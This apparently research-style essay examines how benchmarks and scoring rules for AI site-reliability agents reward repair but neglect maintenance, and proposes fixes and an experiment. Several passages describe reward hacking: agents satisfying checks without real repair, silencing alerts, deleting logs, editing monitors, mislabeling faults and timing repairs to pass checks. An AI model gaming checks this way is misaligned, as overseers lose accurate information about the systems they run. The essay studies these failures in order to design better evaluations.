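Among the attempts that Fu and colleagues could track after a complete fix, agents that changed nothing further passed 70 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for those that made more changes. The comparison is not controlled, since an agent is more likely to keep working when it sees something still wrong. But it suggests that unnecessary intervention can damage a computer service, much as inspections seem to have damaged some aircraft.

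Across eight models, the pass rate rose from 39.2 percent at the lowest reasoning effort to 43.8 percent at the highest, a difference that could be due to chance, while the average cost more than doubled.

Some agents also tried to satisfy the checks instead of repairing the service. It is hard to say how often, because the estimates depend heavily on which model judges the attempts. Fu and colleagues asked four language models to judge the same 2,272 attempts. The models flagged between 15 and 68 percent as at least suspicious, and between 0 and 3.2 percent as serious attempts to exploit the test.

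### Ninety minutes of overlapping faults

Tests of a single incident end before the agent has to deal with the consequences of its earlier decisions. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead ran services for about 90 minutes and introduced around 60 faults during the first hour, with several usually active at once. The test software woke the agent every two minutes and let it keep notes between turns.

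An agent earns a third of a point for linking a fault to its alerts, another third for then finding the cause, and the last third for repairing the fault. Its score is the average over all the faults, multiplied by 100. Attempting a forbidden action halves the score. If an agent links 45 of 60 faults to their alerts, finds the cause of 30 of those, and repairs one, its score is (45 + 30 + 1) ÷ 180 × 100, or about 42.

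The best real score was similar, at 41.3, and came almost entirely from the first two stages. No method repaired more than 2.4 percent of the faults, and the method that repaired the most was a fixed set of rules with no language model. Several agents left customers worse off than doing nothing would have.

These results probably understate what agents can do. Tian and colleagues tested only two language models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, neither among the strongest available. The test also removed each fault after only four to twelve minutes, so a slow but correct repair scored nothing. One agent scored 25.4 in the full test but 38.9 in shorter runs with five faults, although those runs differed in other ways too.

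SRE-Marathon is continuous, but it does not test maintenance. An agent that spent the whole run checking disks and renewing certificates would score zero. A fixed schedule determines which faults arrive, so preventive work cannot stop any of them. The test also eventually removes every fault, so neglect has no lasting consequences.

ITBench, SREGym, Incident-Arena and InfraBench also leave out recurring upkeep, because their tasks all begin with something to repair or set up. Their durability checks catch a setting the agent forgot to save, but miss a disk that takes three weeks to fill.

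This could matter more as developers start to use such tests for training. Clark and colleagues say the next step for SREGym is a training environment for agents, and Tian and colleagues suggest that their metrics could serve as training objectives. An agent trained only on these tests would practice repairing services but not looking after them.

### Goals that end and goals that continue

Researchers who program software agents have long distinguished achievement goals from maintenance goals. According to *What is an intelligent system?* (2020), an agent drops an achievement goal after reaching it. A maintenance goal is a condition the agent must preserve, so the agent keeps the goal even after an initial success. The paper's example is a thermostat, whose goal is to keep the temperature within a range.

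"Repair the login service" is an achievement goal, and "keep at least a tenth of this disk free" is a maintenance goal. A tester can score the first by checking the service once, but has to score the second over a period, for example by the share of days on which the disk had enough space.

Maintenance goals also have no end point against which to measure progress. *Estimating the Progress of Maintenance Goals*, by Thangarajah, Harland and Yorke-Smith, has to work out what it means for such a goal to be partly complete before proposing a way for an agent to estimate its progress.

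*Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) further divides maintenance goals into reactive and proactive ones. An agent with a reactive goal restores the condition after it has been violated, as when a robot refuels because its tank has dropped below a set level. An agent with a proactive goal tries to prevent the violation. At the time, almost all agent-programming platforms of the type the paper discusses supported only reactive goals.

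A repeat-based metric fits achievement goals well, because a goal that the agent has really achieved should not need achieving again next week. It fits maintenance goals badly, because they require repeated work. If a robot's goal requires it to refuel every day, the metric would count every refueling after the first as a repeat.

Current software can support both tasks that end and duties that recur. In *Prime Agent* (2026), a system for running language-model agents, a goal ends when the agent marks it complete, while a feature called a heartbeat starts a new turn at scheduled times. A heartbeat lets the agent check the disk every morning, but whether it does anything useful then depends on its instructions and training.

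Tests of long-running work are only starting to cover recurring duties. According to *CEO-Bench* (2026), most evaluations of language models stop at a target state or a single finished product. The two exceptions it names both involve recurring chores. In Vending-Bench, agents run a vending machine over many days, and in AccountingBench, they close a company's books each month. In CEO-Bench, agents run a simulated company and have to make investments that pay off much later.

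Agents in CEO-Bench that ran inside the coding tools Claude Code and Codex took fewer turns per simulated day and did worse. This is consistent with the agents neglecting routine work, but they may have done worse for other reasons.

*Push Your Agent* (2026) tested persistence more directly by asking agents to find a set number of distinct, valid items. Many could find 10 but failed when the target was 50 or 100. In a standard setup, GPT-4.1 mini, an older model, succeeded in 8 percent of tasks, and 92 percent of its submissions were duplicates. In a setup designed for this kind of task, it succeeded in 72 percent and submitted no duplicates. Poor persistence can therefore come from the software around a model as well as the model itself. Finding 100 items is still an achievement goal, though, because the work ends at the hundredth.

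### A disk that fills every 20 days

An invented case shows how a repeat-based metric would affect an agent with a standing duty. A company must keep its security logs for a year, and it stores them on a disk that starts the year empty and fills every 20 days. Just before the disk is full, an alert prompts the agent to move the old logs to an archive. If nobody moves them, the service keeps working for customers but stops recording new logs.

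The metric counts any job on the disk within 30 days of the last one as a repeat. The agent cleans the disk every 20 days from day 20 to day 360, so 17 of its 18 clean-ups, all but the first, count as repeats.

The agent could instead double the size of the disk at the start of the year, so that it fills every 40 days, or silence the alert and do nothing.

| What the agent does | Clean-ups a year | Repeats | Days of logs lost |
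|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans the disk every 20 days | 18 | 17 | 0 |
| Doubles the disk and cleans it every 40 days | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Silences the alert | 0 | 0 | 345 |

The metric correctly scores enlarging the disk above frequent clean-ups. About half of the 18 clean-ups were avoidable if the agent could have enlarged the disk from the start. But the agent that loses 345 days of logs gets the same perfect score as the one that enlarges the disk. If the company also rewards agents for doing fewer jobs, silencing the alert earns the highest reward.

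Changing the counting window would not solve this. With a 45-day window, eight of the nine clean-ups on the larger disk would count as repeats, while the silenced alert would still score zero. With a 15-day window, none of the three choices would have any repeats, so the metric would no longer favor the larger disk.

The metric also gives the agent no reason to make a repair last longer than the window. A disk that fills every 31 days scores as well as one that takes a year to fill.

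### Scoring standing duties

A company could correct this with four changes to the score:

- A register lists the agent's standing duties, such as keeping the logs for a year, and how often each should need work. Work on a registered duty does not count as a repeat.
- A durability check tests each repair after a restart and again some weeks later.
- A separate system measures the condition that matters, which here is whether the company can still read each day's logs.
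- The agent loses points for every day on which it fails in a duty.

Suppose the agent loses 1 point for each clean-up, 4 for doubling the disk, and 2 for each day of missing logs. It would then lose 18 points a year by cleaning every 20 days, 9 + 4 = 13 by doubling the disk, and 690 by silencing the alert. Automatic archiving would be better still if the agent could set it up for a 6-point penalty. Without the small penalty for each clean-up, the agent would have no reason to reduce the work.

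Over a full year, a penalty of more than about 0.05 points a day for missing logs is enough to make regular cleaning score better than silencing the alert. But no penalty is large enough if the evaluation ends before day 20, because an agent that silenced the alert loses no logs until then. An hour-long test can reveal this neglect only if it speeds up the clock or starts with the disk almost full.

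An agent could try to exploit each of the four parts. The obvious way to exploit the register is to relabel a recurring fault as a standing duty. To prevent this, the company can let agents propose entries but require a person to approve them. The expected frequency also helps. If a disk that normally fills every 20 days starts filling every five, something has probably broken, and the extra visits should count as repeat failures until someone finds out why.

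A register can also be incomplete. An agent gets no credit for performing an unlisted duty and loses nothing by ignoring it. Service desks and power networks have a similar problem whenever they exempt a category of work, because someone has to decide what belongs in it.

If the agent can predict when a durability check will happen, it can choose a repair that lasts just long enough to pass. Checking at random times makes this harder. Frequent restarts can help reveal temporary fixes, but they interrupt the service, so a company would have to limit how often it restarts a live system.

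The measure of condition is the most important part and perhaps the easiest to get wrong. If the company measured only free space, the agent could get a perfect score by deleting the logs. An agent that can edit the monitoring system can also change the reading without changing anything on the disk.

One way to prevent the second problem is to keep the repair agent away from the checks. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (Li, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental system that splits the work between two AI roles. One writes the general health checks from a person's description of a healthy service, and the other repairs the service, so the repairer cannot redefine success. The checks are ordinary programs that run all the time, and the system calls a language model only when a check detects a problem, so constant monitoring takes little computation.

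After a repair, the same system saves instructions for dealing with similar faults. Across 11 applications, these instructions cut the time to resolve recurring faults by 52 percent. A company that counts only how often faults recur would miss this improvement, because each fault still comes back as often as before. Measuring only repair time, however, would give the system no credit for preventing the fault.

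The penalty for missed duties can encourage pointless work if it depends on activity, as the rule against doing nothing seems to have done in the bearing study. Basing the penalty on missing logs instead of missed clean-ups avoids this. A very high penalty could still make the agent clean the disk every day to be safe, although the penalty for each clean-up would discourage that.

### Customer-service agents paid by the resolution

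Some companies that sell AI agents for customer service charge for each conversation the agent resolves. The definition of a resolution determines how much the customer pays and how the seller benefits from improving the agent. A contract might count a conversation as resolved only if the person confirms that the answer helped, or it might also count conversations where the person stops replying.

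Suppose an agent handles 1,000 conversations for a shop and answers 600 of them correctly. Half of those 600 customers confirm that the answer helped, and the rest leave without replying. Another 200 give up in frustration without replying, and the last 200 ask for a human. At $1 per resolution, the shop pays $300 if the contract requires confirmation and $800 if silence also counts as a resolution. The first figure is too low and the second too high, because both rules treat customers who leave without replying the same way, whether they are satisfied or frustrated.

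The contract also has to specify how returning customers are billed. If every conversation counts as a new sale, a customer who returns twice with the same unsolved problem can generate three fees. The seller then profits from repeat failures, which a repeat-based metric would usually penalize.

Canceling the fee whenever a customer contacts the agent again within, for example, seven days would remove that profit, but it would also penalize necessary repeat contacts. If a customer asked about a delivery on Monday and a refund for something else on Thursday, the seller would lose a fee it had earned. The seller would then have a reason to make the agent harder to reach, or to focus on customers who rarely need help.

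A fairer rule would cancel the fee only when the customer returns with the same problem, and someone other than the seller should judge whether it is the same. Without that judgment, the contract, like the LATAM Airlines data, would not separate new questions from unsolved ones.

### How to test the claim about neglect

The claim that penalizing repeat work would make AI agents neglect upkeep is an inference from the maintenance model and the learned schedulers. In the model, penalizing every visit lengthens the best interval between visits, and the schedulers let machines fail when that gave a better score. Tests of operations agents also found that agents often stop at a visible sign of success, but none of those tests varied a penalty on repeats, so they do not show how an agent would respond to one.

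The effect may be small. Language models learn from a great deal of human writing about good engineering practice, so an agent may keep cleaning the disk whatever the score. An agent also has no reason to respond to the penalty unless its developer used the score in training, a company used it to choose between agents, or the score appears in the agent's instructions.

A fairly simple experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would have agents run a simulated service for 180 days on a sped-up clock. The service would have occasional faults and standing duties, such as archiving logs, renewing certificates and testing backups. It would also have a few useless chores, to show whether a penalty reduces waste as well as needed work.

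The researchers would assign each run at random to one of three scores:

1. The score rewards working services and ignores repeats.
2. The score also subtracts points for every return within 30 days.
3. The score subtracts points only for repeat failures and exempts registered duties.

The first group would show how much upkeep the agents do without a penalty, which distinguishes neglect caused by the penalty from inability. If the claim is right, agents in the second group would skip more necessary duties than agents in either other group. If they skipped only useless chores, the penalty would be working as its designers intended.

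An independent program would record the state of the disks, certificates and backups without affecting the agent's score. Some duties should cause a failure before day 180 if neglected, and others only afterward. An agent that skips only the second kind is responding to the length of the test as well as to the penalty.

The researchers should run the experiment twice, first with the score described in the agents' instructions and then with agents trained on it. An agent may ignore a penalty it only reads about but still learn to avoid repeat work over thousands of practice runs. If agents kept up 80 percent of a given duty without the penalty and 60 percent with it, about 80 independent runs in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.
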